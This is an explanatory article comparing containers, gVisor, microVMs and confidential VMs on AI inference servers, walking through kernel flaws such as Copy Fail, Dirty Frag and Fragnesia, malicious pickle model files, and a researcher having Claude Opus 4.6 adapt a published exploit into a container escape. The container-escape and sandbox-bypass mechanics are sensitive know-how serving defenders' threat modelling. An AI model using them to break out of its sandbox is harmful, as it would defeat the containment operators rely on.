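# Containers, user-space kernels, microVMs and confidential VMs: what each trusts and which attacker each stops on AI servers

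## Trust boundaries, and who attacks an AI server

Isolation means running a program so that a fault or an attack inside it does not spread to the rest of the machine. Cloud companies rely on it to rent one physical server to many customers. Companies that serve AI models rely on it because their servers open model files published by strangers and run code written by customers or by the models themselves. The same servers hold the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and users' private text. These servers use four kinds of isolation: containers, user-space kernels, microVMs and confidential virtual machines. Each depends on different assumptions, so an attacker stopped by one may get through another.

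### One server, step by step

A server with a single job might run one program that loads a model file from disk, copies the weights to a GPU (graphics processing unit, the chip that does most of the model's arithmetic), then answers requests from the network. Running a trained model is called inference, so this program is called an inference server. vLLM and SGLang are two common ones.

The inference server cannot access the disk, the GPU or the network card directly, because the processor runs ordinary programs in a restricted mode, where they cannot control hardware or read each other's memory. Only the kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in unrestricted mode. When the server needs something outside its own memory, it makes a system call: it supplies a number identifying the type of request and a few arguments, then executes an instruction that switches the processor to the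 kernel's code. The kernel checks whether the request is allowed and, if so, does the work and returns the result. The server makes one system call to open the model file and more to read it, and others to receive a user's request from the network and send back the answer.

Copying the weights to the GPU also involves the device driver, the code that operates the hardware. The core of a GPU driver runs inside the kernel with full kernel privileges, so a bug there is a kernel bug. Programs reach the driver mostly through a system call named ioctl, which does little more than pass along a command number and a block of data. Each driver defines its own commands, so a GPU server has a large interface that a plain web server lacks.

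According to the *Security Model* of gVisor, an isolation system developed by Google, an attacker typically exploits a kernel bug by opening an odd combination of files or network connections, passing carefully malformed arguments, and running several threads at once so that two operations collide. Attacks on the Linux bug Dirty Cow used such a collision. A program raced its own threads against each other while the kernel was setting up a fresh page of memory, and gained control of a page that belonged to the system. An attacker can often use that control to take over the whole machine. The *Security Model* also defines the attack surface as all the interactions a malicious program can have with the rest of the system. For the inference server, that means every system call it may make and every driver command behind those calls.

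A virtual machine changes which kernel receives those calls. It is a computer implemented in software, with its own memory, virtual disk, virtual network card and kernel, called the guest kernel. The physical server and the operating system that runs directly on it are the host. Modern processors have hardware support for virtual machines, and on Linux a part of the kernel named KVM drives it. A separate host program, the virtual machine monitor (VMM), creates the machine and supplies its virtual devices. If the inference server runs in a virtual machine, its call to open the model file goes to the guest kernel. Control passes to the VMM only when the guest needs the physical disk, and the VMM then makes its own system call to the host.

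### What must be correct, and what an attacker can reach

A trust boundary separates code that someone trusts with a resource from code that they do not, and it includes the interface through which the two sides communicate. In the simplest version of the example server, a boundary runs between the inference server and the kernel, and the two communicate through system calls.

The trusted computing base, or TCB, is all the code and hardware that must work correctly for a boundary to hold. In *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) contrasted it with the much larger rest of the system, which can misbehave without harming security. They called a system "fail-secure" if a failure outside the TCB may deny access that should be granted but never grants access that should be denied. A component can be "trusted" in this sense without deserving trust, so a kernel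 full of bugs is still part of the TCB if its failure would break the boundary.

A system can have a large TCB, the code that must be correct, but a small attack surface, the code an attacker can reach. One example is Firecracker, the VMM that Amazon Web Services built for its own cloud. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) counts about 50,000 lines of code in it, against more than 1.4 million in QEMU, the general-purpose VMM that it replaced. But Firecracker leaves disk access, scheduling and memory management to the host's Linux kernel, which the paper acknowledges makes the TCB larger. The TCB therefore includes much of that kernel, which is far larger than either VMM, though code inside the virtual machine can trigger only a small part of the kernel's code.

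Containers on the same host share its kernel and can call it directly. An administrator can restrict this access with a seccomp filter, a Linux mechanism that limits which system calls a process may make. Agache and colleagues report that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical installation of Ubuntu Linux needs 224, so a tight filter breaks a lot of software. The filter reduces how much of the kernel an attacker can reach, but the kernel enforces the filter and so stays in the TCB.

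Which code an attacker can reach matters as much as how much. Agache and colleagues cite a finding that only 3% of kernel bugs lie in the code that programs use most often, so an attacker has a better chance of finding bugs in rarely used code. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) caution in *AI Code Sandboxes* that a small attack surface limits the code an attacker can reach, but measuring its size doesn't show how many bugs that code contains.

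Benchmarks can mislead about how much of the host kernel an attacker can reach. In *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms*, van Rijn and Rellermeyer (2021) ran the same benchmarks on several platforms and recorded which host kernel functions ran, giving more weight to those attackers were more likely to exploit. Firecracker called into the host kernel more than any other platform, and gVisor more than ordinary containers. This doesn't show that containers are safer, because a benchmark makes only the calls it needs, whereas an attacker in a container can look for rarely used calls and choose their arguments. The researchers warn that their measure also misses defence in depth, the further barriers behind the one an attacker has broken.

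A small example separates the two ideas better than any count. Suppose the model file contains hostile code, and the code exploits a bug in whichever kernel answers its system calls. In a container that is the host's kernel, and the attacker now has the server. In a virtual machine it is the guest kernel. The attacker controls everything inside the virtual machine and has gained very little against the host, because the design counts the guest kernel as untrusted from the start. That is why, as Agache and colleagues point out, a guest kernel can offer every feature Linux has without weakening the host's position. The guest kernel may run to millions of lines and be riddled with faults, and the host's TCB is no bigger for it. (The attacker does gain something. A guest kernel can send the VMM requests that an ordinary program inside the guest cannot, so the next interface is now fully open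 to attack.)

If the weights are inside that virtual machine, though, the attacker has them, because the guest kernel is part of the TCB that protects them. A TCB always belongs to a particular boundary around a particular resource, so calling software trusted or untrusted makes no sense without naming the resource.

### Four levels of isolation

Andronchik and Lokhmakov describe every sandbox as a stack, with the untrusted program on top, then the kernel that handles its system calls, then a mediator, then the host's kernel. An escape, an attack in which code inside the isolated environment gains control of the host, has to pass through the mediator. The levels of isolation differ mainly in what sits between the program and the host's kernel. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* places them on a spectrum, along which more of the operating system's work moves from the host's kernel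 into the isolated environment.

A container is a group of processes that share the host's kernel but see only their own files, processes and network, because a Linux feature called namespaces hides everything else. Every system call still goes to the host's kernel, and gVisor's introduction for security researchers calls such a workload "only one system call away from host compromise". gVisor is an alternative to this design, so its developers have a reason to stress the risk. The description is fair, but the call must hit a bug that the system call filter has left within reach.

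A user-space kernel is an ordinary program on the host that answers a container's system calls itself, so few of them reach the host kernel. gVisor is the main example. *ClawLess (2026)*, a security design for AI agents, describes the approach as a trustworthy layer between a possibly malicious program and a vulnerable kernel.

A microVM is a virtual machine with its own guest kernel and a small VMM that offers few virtual devices. Each device adds code that the guest can attack. Even running the machine with a display adds something to exploit, according to Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026). Amazon's Lambda and Fargate services run on Firecracker microVMs. According to *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox design for coding agents, the commercial agent platforms E2B and Vercel Sandbox use them as well.

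A confidential VM is a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts, so the host's operator and software cannot read it. The hardware can supply an attestation, a signed statement of what software the machine started with, which a customer can check remotely before sending it anything secret.

### Four attackers

An attacker who writes a malicious model file at first controls only that file's contents. Someone has to download the file and load it, and on many servers loading it is enough to run the attacker's code. Models often come in pickle, a Python storage format that lets a file run code while a program reads it, as Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* explains. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes an example from March 2026. The repository posed as a Qwen2 language model on Hugging Face, the largest public site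 for sharing models, but it contained no real weights, only 10.2 kilobytes of pickle that connected back to the attacker's machine and accepted commands. It stayed up for three days and was downloaded 108 times, and no scanner on the site had flagged it. Attackers can also hide code in a model's chat template, the text pattern that arranges a conversation for the model. The Hacker News (2026) reported a flaw in SGLang that let such code run on the server when a certain kind of request arrived. This attacker wants access to whatever the loading program can reach, and a foothold for going further.

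An outsider who has taken over an inference server already controls the running program, having exploited a fault in how it handles network requests. *vLLM Serving Framework Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution*, a page by the security vendor PointGuard AI, lists stolen credentials, altered models and movement to other machines among the possible results of such a fault in vLLM. The attacker can do much of the damage without escaping the container or VM, because the program already has the weights in memory and users' requests passing through it. gVisor's developers say that an attacker who breaks into a program inside their sandbox keeps access to everything the sandbox may access.

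A paying tenant, one customer of a service that runs several customers' work on shared hardware, needs no fault to get code running, because the service already runs the tenant's code. While the account is active, the tenant can legitimately try one system call after another, looking for a way to reach other customers' data or model weights. Services put customers on the same machine because it saves money. Agache and colleagues estimate that a server with a terabyte of memory could hold 8,000 of Lambda's smallest functions, so a separate server for each customer would be very wasteful. On a GPU server the driver is the obvious target. According to gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*, driver operations go on to the host's own kernel drivers even under gVisor. A tenant can also try side channels, in which information leaks through timing, shared caches or other physical effects instead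 of through a permitted interface. gVisor's developers leave defence against those to the host's kernel and hardware.

The host's operator owns or administers the physical machine and starts with control of everything beneath the workload. Cohere's *Security Model* notes that the infrastructure provider can read anything in the host's memory unless confidential computing prevents it. *OpenPcc (2026)*, a design for private model serving, points out that a company serving models from its own machines can read every request in plain text, while a company renting virtual machines has to worry about the cloud provider, which can examine the machines' memory and analyse their network traffic. AI companies also rent servers, so they have their own reasons to guard against the operator. Anthropic, which published Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), gives the security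 of its model weights as one reason to make data readable only on servers that can prove what they are.

An operator can be a threat without malice. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, by Reshetova and Bilbao, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, refers to a "misbehaving host" and stresses that a small trusted computing base (TCB) has value even when nobody at the provider means harm. A tenant who escapes onto the host also gains the operator's powers and can use them against the other tenants there.

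### Two directions of protection

Containers, user-space kernels and microVMs protect the host, and through it the neighbours, from the workload. They do not protect the workload from the host, which can read a microVM's memory as easily as a container's. Reshetova and Bilbao similarly describe the traditional Linux view, in which the main attacker is an ordinary program that attacks through system calls and drivers, and the hardware and firmware are assumed to be sound.

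A confidential VM also protects the workload from the host. The host still creates the machine, schedules it and supplies its devices, but the design places the host outside the TCB for the workload's secrets. Reshetova and Bilbao leave denial of service out of their threat model, since a host can always withhold processor time or memory. This is consistent with the principle in Lampson and colleagues' work that an untrusted part can refuse service but should be unable to grant itself access.

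In a confidential VM, the processor and its firmware, a component that Reshetova and Bilbao call the security manager, and the guest kernel replace the host in the TCB. In the earlier example, the guest kernel's failure did not harm the host. Here the guest kernel has to keep a hostile host out, even though the host controls nearly everything the kernel receives from outside. The host can pass it malformed data, a false time, or predictable input for its random number generator. The host also supplies the guest's firmware, kernel and start-up settings, so nobody should rely on them until an attestation has confirmed them.

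*ClawLess* says that confidential containers, which run inside this kind of protected environment, remove the VMM from the trusted code. That is right for the workload's secrets, but the VMM remains in the TCB for the host's safety because it still handles whatever the guest sends it. Encrypting the guest's memory does not make those requests less dangerous. Encryption also does not help against a malicious model file that the customer has loaded into the confidential VM, because the file's code runs inside the VM, where the memory is readable.

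### What to ask of a boundary

*SideKernel* declines to rank two isolation methods because the ranking depends on the threat model, that is, on which attacker the methods must stop. Other published comparisons should also be read with their threat models in mind. Andronchik and Lokhmakov assume one operator running untrusted code on infrastructure that the operator trusts, and they exclude side channels and attacks between tenants. Their results can guide a company that runs its own coding agents, but a cloud provider with rival customers on one machine needs other evidence.

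The questions to ask about any system, flaw or experiment are what it trusts, what it exposes and whom it stops. In an ordinary container, the example server trusts the whole host kernel, including the GPU driver, and the software that sets up the container. It exposes every system call the filter allows and every driver command reachable through those calls. Without a kernel exploit, an attacker who supplies a malicious file or takes over the inference server from outside stays inside the container, though the weights may well be in there too. The container doesn't stop a tenant with a working exploit for the kernel or the driver, or the host's operator, who can already reach into it from the host.

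## Containers built from namespaces: the Copy Fail bug of 2026

The Linux kernel has no single object that corresponds to a container. *The Shared Kernel Is the Real Problem in Container Security*, by the container-isolation vendor Edera, describes a container as an ordinary process with a few extra pointers to namespaces and cgroups. A program on the host called the container runtime (usually runc) sets up these restrictions and then starts the customer's program inside them. The runtime normally runs as root, the Linux administrator account, so it belongs to the TCB too.

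### How a runtime assembles a container

A namespace gives a process its own version of a resource that the kernel would otherwise share across the whole machine. With its own process namespace, the inference server from the earlier example cannot see or stop processes outside the container. A mount namespace gives it a separate directory tree, a network namespace separate addresses and ports, and a user namespace separate user accounts. Control groups, or cgroups, cap the memory, processor time and number of processes a container may use, so one runaway job cannot starve the rest. On GPU servers, NVIDIA's Container Toolkit also makes the GPU's device files and driver libraries available inside the container.

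Linux divides root's powers into about forty capabilities, such as configuring the network or loading new code into the kernel. The runtime takes most of them away, so a program running as root in a container can't do most of what root can do on the host. The seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs at every system call. Docker installs a default filter unless the user chooses another. A Linux security module, usually AppArmor on Ubuntu and Debian or SELinux on Red Hat's systems, applies further rules deeper in the kernel, just before the kernel opens a file or creates a network connection.

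The host's kernel enforces all these restrictions, and its parts are not isolated from one another. A memory error in a rarely used network protocol can overwrite the data that the filter or the capabilities depend on, so the whole kernel is in the TCB. The code that implements the restrictions also has bugs. In *CrackArmor* (2026), Qualys reported several flaws in AppArmor, including memory errors in its kernel code and a way to remove a protective profile already in force.

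### One page cache for every container

Reading from a disk is slow, so the kernel keeps recently used parts of files in memory, in small blocks called pages. When a process reads a file or runs a program, the kernel supplies the copy in this page cache if there is one. Arges, Zaman and Islam point out in *How Cloudflare responded to the “Copy Fail” Linux vulnerability* that changing a program's cached page in effect edits the program for every user until the kernel drops that page.

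No namespace divides the page cache. A mount namespace changes the path by which a process finds a file, but the cached pages belong to the underlying file, whichever container opened it. *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026), a two-part account from the security company Theori, explains how much containers share as a result. A container image consists of layers, each a bundle of files, and the runtime stores each distinct layer only once per server. For example, a payments service and an unrelated web application may share a Python layer, and a database may share the Debian Linux layer beneath it.

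This is normally safe because containers may only read the common layers. When a container writes to one of those files, the kernel first copies the file for that container. Sharing the layers saves disk space and memory, but it is safe only if every write goes through the code that makes the copy.

### The fault and its history

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) let an unprivileged process change cached files without going through that code. The bug was in kernel code reached through AF_ALG, an interface that lets ordinary programs have the kernel encrypt or decrypt data. Im traces it to changes made in three different years.

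In 2011 the kernel gained a routine for IPsec, a protocol for encrypted network links, that used its caller's output memory as scratch space. This was harmless because only other kernel code called the routine. In 2015 developers let ordinary programs call such routines through the AF_ALG interface and pass in file data by reference, so the routines worked directly on the file's cached pages. That year, a change to the IPsec routine made it write four bytes past the end of its proper output. This was still harmless, because input and output occupied separate memory and the cached pages were used only as input. A 2017 optimisation used one list of memory pages for both, so a file's cached pages could now sit at the end of the output, where the four bytes landed.

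An attacker could choose the file, the position and the four bytes to write, and could repeat the write at will. The attacker needed only to run code as an ordinary user on a kernel from between 2017 and the fix, with permission to read the target file and access to AF_ALG, which mainstream distributions leave enabled. Unlike Dirty Cow, Copy Fail did not rely on a race that might crash the machine, and Im reports that the same 732-byte script gave root on Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat Enterprise Linux and SUSE. The kernel never marked the altered page for saving, so the file on disk stayed intact and tools that compare disk files with known checksums did not detect the change.

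Taeyang Lee, a Theori researcher, suspected that feeding cached pages to the cryptography code was dangerous, and gave that hint to Xint Code, an AI tool for finding bugs. The scan took about an hour. Theori reported the bug on 23 March 2026. On 1 April, kernel developers committed a fix that separates input from output again, and Theori published its findings on 29 April.

Two days later the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to be under attack (Coopersmith, 2026, *CVE-2026-31431*), citing evidence of active exploitation (The Hacker News, 2026). In the listing, CISA doesn't say whether the attackers were breaking out of containers or becoming root on ordinary machines.

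### From one container to its neighbours and the host

Inside a container, the attacker could become root by altering a program that runs with root's powers for anyone who starts it, but this gains little by itself because the container's root account has few capabilities. The greater danger is to other containers on the same server. Im's demonstration altered a Python library file from one container, and a hardened payments service in another then loaded the altered code because both images contained the same Python layer. Copy Fail only writes, so it does not directly reveal new data, but the altered code can leak secrets when the other container runs it with its own access. On an AI server, that container could be running vLLM, which is written largely in Python and holds the model weights in memory.

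Many images overlap because they are built on the same few public ones. Im also notes that a tenant with permission to start containers can deliberately choose the same base image as the victim and may be able to request the same server.

After a 2019 flaw let containers overwrite runc, its developers made it run from a temporary private copy. They later replaced the copy with a read-only view of the host's own file so that containers could share its cached pages. That change exposed the host, because a read-only view doesn't protect against a bug that bypasses write permission. Im altered the cached runc from inside an unprivileged container, and the host later ran it as root. This gave Im a root shell on an Amazon cloud server running Kubernetes, the software that distributes containers across many machines.

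### Which controls helped

Docker's default filter did not stop the exploit because it allowed AF_ALG. In Kubernetes, neither the default filter nor the "Restricted" security standard blocked the call the exploit used, according to a summary in Schneier on Security's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* (2026).

In version 29.4.2, Docker (2026) changed its seccomp filter to refuse new AF_ALG sockets (a socket is a program's endpoint for communication, in this case with the kernel). An older system call, socketcall, can create the same sockets, but its arguments sit behind a pointer, which a seccomp filter cannot follow. Docker therefore blocked socketcall entirely, and many 32-bit programs in containers lost their network connections. Version 29.4.3 allowed socketcall again and moved the AF_ALG ban into AppArmor and SELinux rules, which the kernel checks when it creates the socket, whichever system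 call requested it. On a host that runs neither module, a container can still create AF_ALG sockets through socketcall.

This qualifies Im's table of controls, which marks a seccomp filter against AF_ALG as effective. The table rates image scanning and disk scanning as useless here. It lists three systems as stopping the attack: gVisor, which answers most system calls outside the host's kernel; Kata Containers, which puts each group of containers in its own virtual machine; and Amazon's Fargate. E2B, the agent platform built on Firecracker microVMs, also said it was unaffected, and Srnka (2026), in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*, adds that its guest kernels leave out the faulty module. E2B has a commercial interest in this claim, but its reasoning is sound, because the stray bytes land in the page cache of whichever kernel handled the request, and in a microVM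 that is the guest's.

Test results for ordinary containers varied with what each tester tried. dragonsreach.it's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) describes an experiment for the GNOME project's build servers, which use rootless containers, the kind that an unprivileged user can start. Their user namespace maps root in the container to an ordinary account on the host. The exploit produced a root prompt in the container, but it had only that account's powers on the host. A day later the author added, as a correction, that other containers built on the same image layers could still run altered files.

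Red Hat (2026) published a similar test by Sean Rickerd on OpenShift, its Kubernetes product. Rickerd became root in the container within seconds, but failed to reach the host by several standard routes, such as entering the host's namespaces or loading a kernel module, because they all need privileges that OpenShift had removed. He does not mention trying to alter runc or another container's files, and Im published the route through runc two weeks later. The test is therefore good evidence that capabilities, SELinux and user namespaces can confine a root account, but weak evidence that they protect the page cache.

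### Dirty Frag and later bugs

Blocking AF_ALG did not stop the next bug, Dirty Frag, which the researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed on 7 May 2026. Kim's *dirtyfrag* places it in the same class as Copy Fail. It combines two faults that write to the page cache, one in the kernel's IPsec code and one in RxRPC, a little-used network protocol. SANS Internet Storm Center explains that Dirty Frag attacks the decryption code there directly. Kim published before most distributions had a patch because someone had broken the agreement to keep the bug secret. The University of Cologne's *Vulnerabilities CVE-2026-43284* (2026) advised administrators to disable three kernel modules. On 13 May it told them to keep the modules disabled even on kernels with the Dirty Frag fix, because of a variant called Fragnesia.

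Fragnesia gives the best evidence for layered controls. The attack needs capabilities over the network, which an unprivileged user can get by becoming root in a new user namespace. Red Hat tried it on OpenShift with a vulnerable kernel. In a default container, the system refused to create the namespace. Rickerd then loosened the settings step by step, ending with a privileged container and no seccomp filter, but SELinux still blocked the step that assigns accounts inside the namespace. The attack never reached the faulty code. User namespaces make a container's root account harmless on the host, but they can also give unprivileged users access to kernel code that Linux otherwise reserves for administrators.

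Such controls work when the faulty code is code the container doesn't need. Exploiting GhostLock, a flaw present since 2011, takes only regular threading calls, according to ITPro's *Cyber researchers sound alarm over a 15-year-old Linux kernel flaw*. A filter that blocked those calls would break most software. Nebula Security, which found the flaw, said its exploit is 97% reliable and also escapes containers.

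### The dispute over containers as a boundary

The security company Depthfirst said in September that "containers are no longer a security boundary," according to Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries*. Depthfirst had just demonstrated its own container escape, through the sockets that programs on the same machine use to communicate. Kernel developers had fixed the flaw on 6 August. When Depthfirst released working exploit code on 22 September, Ubuntu had still not shipped the fix for any of its three affected long-term releases, according to The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026).

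Exploits have also become cheap. *Do containers still contain?* (2026), by a security specialist who blogs as raesene, describes giving Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the published account of another 2026 kernel bug and an exploit that worked only on ordinary hosts. The model, which had a virtual machine for testing, produced a working container escape in two hours for $13. That price covers adapting a known bug, which is what an attacker needs to do while a patch is late.

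Depthfirst also cited 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026. That count needs careful interpretation because the kernel's developers assign CVE numbers (entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) themselves. According to the Linux kernel documentation, almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, so the team is deliberately overcautious and assigns a number to any bug fix it identifies as a possible security matter. *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, a discussion that included Meissner (2026), concerns a July batch of 432 published in about 31 hours. The size of that batch reflects when the team published, not a sudden drop in quality. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, counted 2,308 for the first half of the year, more than for any other vendor, and attributed the figure to responsible reporting, according to Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts,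 Greg KH Says That’s a Good Thing*.

TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of CVEs fixed per kernel release rose from roughly 500 to nearly 2,000, and links the rise to AI tools that find bugs. Every operator therefore has more fixes to install. But the totals include faults in drivers that a given server never loads and in code that a container can't reach because of its filter or missing capabilities. They also don't show how many faults an attacker could use to escape a container. Low counts didn't prove the kernel was safe either, since Copy Fail was in it throughout the years when the counts were about a quarter as high.

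Contrary to Depthfirst's claim, there is a good case that a patched, tightly filtered container is adequate for trusted code. The AI security company XBOW found a kernel flaw that requires the capability to administer the network, so a container without that capability is safe from it. Trusted code is also not written to exploit kernel bugs. Xint's *Copy Fail*, the discoverers' notice to administrators, accordingly ranked agent sandboxes and servers with several tenants as high priorities for patching, and servers that only one team can access as medium. Even raesene, who would not rely on a container where an attacker might run code, does not conclude that people should stop using containers.

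Both conditions are hard to meet. A kernel patch usually takes effect only after a restart, and Arges and colleagues report that even Cloudflare, which builds its own kernels about once a week, restarts its edge servers on a four-week cycle. A program written by a trusted author can still come under an attacker's control when an outsider hijacks the inference server or a model file runs a stranger's code. Raesene's criterion, whether an attacker could execute code in the container, covers both cases and a coding agent's sandbox. Depthfirst's slogan is therefore right for most of the containers that matter on an AI server, but too broad for a company's internal services on a host that runs nothing else.

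A container still confines an attacker who has no working exploit for the host's kernel or the runtime. But for years the kernel exposed an encryption interface that few containers needed, and a tenant with an exploit for it could harm other containers on the host through the page cache without escaping. A tenant who has no exploit today can wait for the next bug and use it before the patch arrives.

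## User-space kernels: gVisor

The host's kernel still carries out every call that a container's seccomp filter allows, so a single bug behind an allowed call, as with Copy Fail, can be enough to compromise the host. gVisor moves that work to its main component, the Sentry, which reimplements the Linux system call interface, memory management, file systems and networking in a program that runs on the host without kernel privileges. Each sandbox gets its own Sentry. Google released the code in 2018, and in October 2026 the developers announced on gVisor's *Blog* that they were donating it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation.

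### The path of one file read

Suppose the inference server from the earlier example runs under gVisor and reads a configuration file. It executes the same system call instruction as on any Linux machine, and a gVisor component called the platform intercepts it. The default platform since 2023 has been systrap.

Systrap uses seccomp to intercept system calls (Bogomolov, 2023, *Releasing Systrap*). When the server makes a call, the host's kernel runs a filter that gVisor attached to the thread in advance. The filter makes the kernel abandon the call and send the thread a signal, which interrupts it and starts a function chosen beforehand, called the signal handler. The handler writes the request into memory shared with the Sentry. The Sentry does the work and returns the result, and the thread continues as if Linux had handled the call.

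Handling a signal for every system call is slow, so gVisor also rewrites the running program. On x86-64 processors, programs commonly load the call's number with a five-byte instruction and make the call with a two-byte one. When the signal handler finds this pattern, gVisor replaces the seven bytes with a jump to code that passes the request straight to the Sentry. The filter stays in place, so any system call instruction that gVisor has not replaced, including any that a hostile program writes, still triggers the signal handler.

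Some older sandboxes intercepted system calls only to approve or refuse them, and let the host's kernel carry out the approved ones. gVisor's *Security Model* objects that such a sandbox may approve a call that reaches a kernel bug, and that another thread may change the call's arguments after the check but before the kernel uses them. gVisor never lets the host's kernel carry out the program's call, so neither problem arises in that form.

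The Sentry now has to get the file. A separate process, the Gofer, owns the container's file system. Google first built the Gofer for remote file systems, which need passwords and keys. gVisor's developers (2023) explained that they keep such secrets out of the Sentry because it shares an execution context with the untrusted program, and they assume an attacker may take it over. Before directfs became the default mode, the Sentry had to go through the Gofer for file operations. In directfs, the Gofer gives the Sentry file descriptors (handles to open files or directories) for the container's directories. The Sentry then opens the configuration file beneath one of them and reads it with its own system calls to the host.

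The server's read therefore led to a host read, but the Sentry composed that call, and the server could not choose its flags or pass it a malformed structure. Other calls produce no matching host call. If the server requests its process ID, the Sentry looks it up in its own table. If the server waits for data from another process in the sandbox, the Sentry may need the host only to put a thread to sleep and wake it later.

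### What the Sentry may ask of the host

A second seccomp filter applies to the Sentry itself. Docker's default filter uses the same Linux mechanism but has to suit almost any program that a customer might put in a container, whereas the Sentry's filter has to suit only one program, whose needs its developers know. One part of gVisor's source code, *package config*, lists every host call that the sandbox may make.

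The permitted calls mostly read and write open files, synchronise threads, set timers and manage signals. The filter blocks calls that would start a new host program or connect to a network address. Programs in the sandbox can still do both, because the Sentry has its own process table and network stack and sends finished packets out through a virtual network device. The filter also checks the arguments of the calls it permits. According to *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor* (Perot, 2024), gVisor builds the filter at start-up from the sandbox's configuration, and some features need a looser filter, including GPU support and host networking, which bypasses the Sentry's network stack.

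Directfs loosened the filter too. The Sentry may now open files on the host, as long as it does not follow symbolic links (files that redirect to another path) or reach procfs, the directory tree where the kernel exposes information about processes. It also holds two capabilities that override ordinary file permissions. gVisor's developers acknowledge that gVisor now relies less on the filter and more on Linux's own file system isolation. The *Security Model* still says that the Sentry may not open new files, but this is true only when directfs is off.

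According to gVisor's *Filesystem* documentation, an administrator can switch directfs off, which slows file access, or put the container's files in a single read-only image that the Sentry maps into its memory. With the image, the Sentry can read the files without calling the host's file system code, and a sandbox with no other host directories needs no Gofer.

### The KVM platform is not an ordinary virtual machine

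gVisor's other supported platform catches system calls with the processor's virtualization hardware, through KVM. No guest Linux kernel boots. According to gVisor's *Platform Guide*, the Sentry acts as both the guest operating system and the VMM, and there is no layer of virtual hardware between the two roles.

An operating system normally stores the address of its system call handler in a processor register. On the KVM platform, gVisor stores the address of its own handler there, as Michael Pratt explained on the project's mailing list in the thread *How gvisor trap to syscall handler in kvm platform* (2018). The server's code runs at the guest's unprivileged level, and when it makes a system call, the processor jumps directly to gVisor's handler. Systrap uses signals to transfer control instead.

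gVisor has no virtual disk or network card for an attacker to probe. A conventional VM usually reserves memory in advance, while a gVisor sandbox can take and return memory as it runs. A guest kernel normally keeps its own page cache, but the Sentry leaves many caching operations to the host, partly to avoid storing the same data twice. Sandboxes that read the same host file may therefore share a cached copy.

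The choice of platform changes which host code has to be correct. Systrap depends on the kernel's seccomp and signal code, and the KVM platform depends on KVM. gVisor's developers argue that virtualization hardware alone makes a system neither safer nor less safe, because safety depends on what the host exposes around it. They have an interest in saying so, since virtual machines are gVisor's main competitor, but they are right that a VM's safety also depends on its VMM and on the device code in the host's kernel.

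### Two barriers and the code behind them

The TCB for the host's safety includes the Sentry, the Go runtime (the library code that manages memory and threads in every Go program), the Gofer, and runsc, the program that launches a sandbox. It also includes the host's kernel because that kernel enforces the restrictions on the Sentry, even though a sandbox can call only a reduced part of it.

A flaw in the Sentry doesn't by itself give an attacker control of the host. If hostile code in the inference server's process exploits a system call that the Sentry handles wrongly and takes over the Sentry, the attacker controls an ordinary host process that has few capabilities and starts in an empty directory tree. That process can make only the host calls on the filter's list. To go further, the attacker needs another bug, either in the host code behind one of those calls or in the Gofer. According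 to gVisor's introduction for security researchers, the Sentry and the Linux kernel share no code, so a bug in one is unlikely to exist in the other.

gVisor's kernel is written in Go, which makes it harder for an attacker to take over. The Linux kernel is written mostly in C, in which a program can write past the end of a block of memory or keep using a block after releasing it. Attackers often exploit such errors to overwrite data that controls what the program does next. Go checks array bounds at run time and releases memory only when nothing refers to it, so a malformed argument that would corrupt a C program's memory usually just crashes the sandbox, without giving the attacker control of it.

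Go does not prevent errors in which two threads change the same data at once, or logic errors such as a missing permission check. Some of the Sentry's code also has to work with raw memory, where Go's memory checks do not apply. The developers confine this code to files whose names end in "unsafe.go" so that reviewers can find it, and they ban linked C code from the Sentry. In the July 2025 version of gVisor's *package systrap*, 7 of the 26 source files are "unsafe.go" files. This package exchanges data with the hostile program through shared memory, so an error there would be especially useful to an attacker.

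The Sentry also grows as users ask for more Linux features. In September 2026 gVisor added support for systemd, the program that starts and manages services on most Linux machines. This required several major new kernel interfaces. Each one gives an attacker more Sentry code to target, though it does not necessarily add any calls to the host.

Some attacks bypass the Sentry. The *Security Model* gives the example of POPSS, a processor-related flaw that an attacker could exploit just by running code, without any particular system call or file. It also affected the Xen hypervisor, which runs virtual machines. Like a VM, gVisor lets the program run its instructions directly on the processor, and it relies on the host's kernel to handle such faults.

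The software that prepares a sandbox can also fail before the Sentry is running. containerd, a widely used program that fetches container images and calls runsc or runc, had several critical flaws in June 2026. One meant that labels an attacker put in an image's configuration could make containerd run a command on the host. According to Google Cloud's security bulletins for GKE, its Kubernetes service, gVisor does not protect against this because containerd processes the labels on the host first. The attacker needed permission to create containers on the cluster. Someone who can only send requests to an inference server doesn't have that permission, but tenants of a service that accepts customers' own container images may have something close to it.

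runsc had a flaw of its own. It starts with root's powers to set up networking and drops them before any untrusted code runs. NVD's *CVE-2025-2713 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes how runsc mishandled file permissions during that early period, so that unprivileged users could access restricted files. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-2713* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, puts the fix in the release of 25 March 2024 and rates the flaw as high severity on one version of the standard scale and medium on another. The description points to someone who already has an account on the host, not to code inside a sandbox.

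### What the developers leave out of scope

gVisor's stated aim is to keep untrusted programs from exploiting kernel bugs through system calls. Besides side channels, its developers leave the host to deal with exhaustion of memory or processor time, through cgroups. They also expect administrators to set network rules outside the sandbox, since a sandboxed program may connect to anything that its configuration permits.

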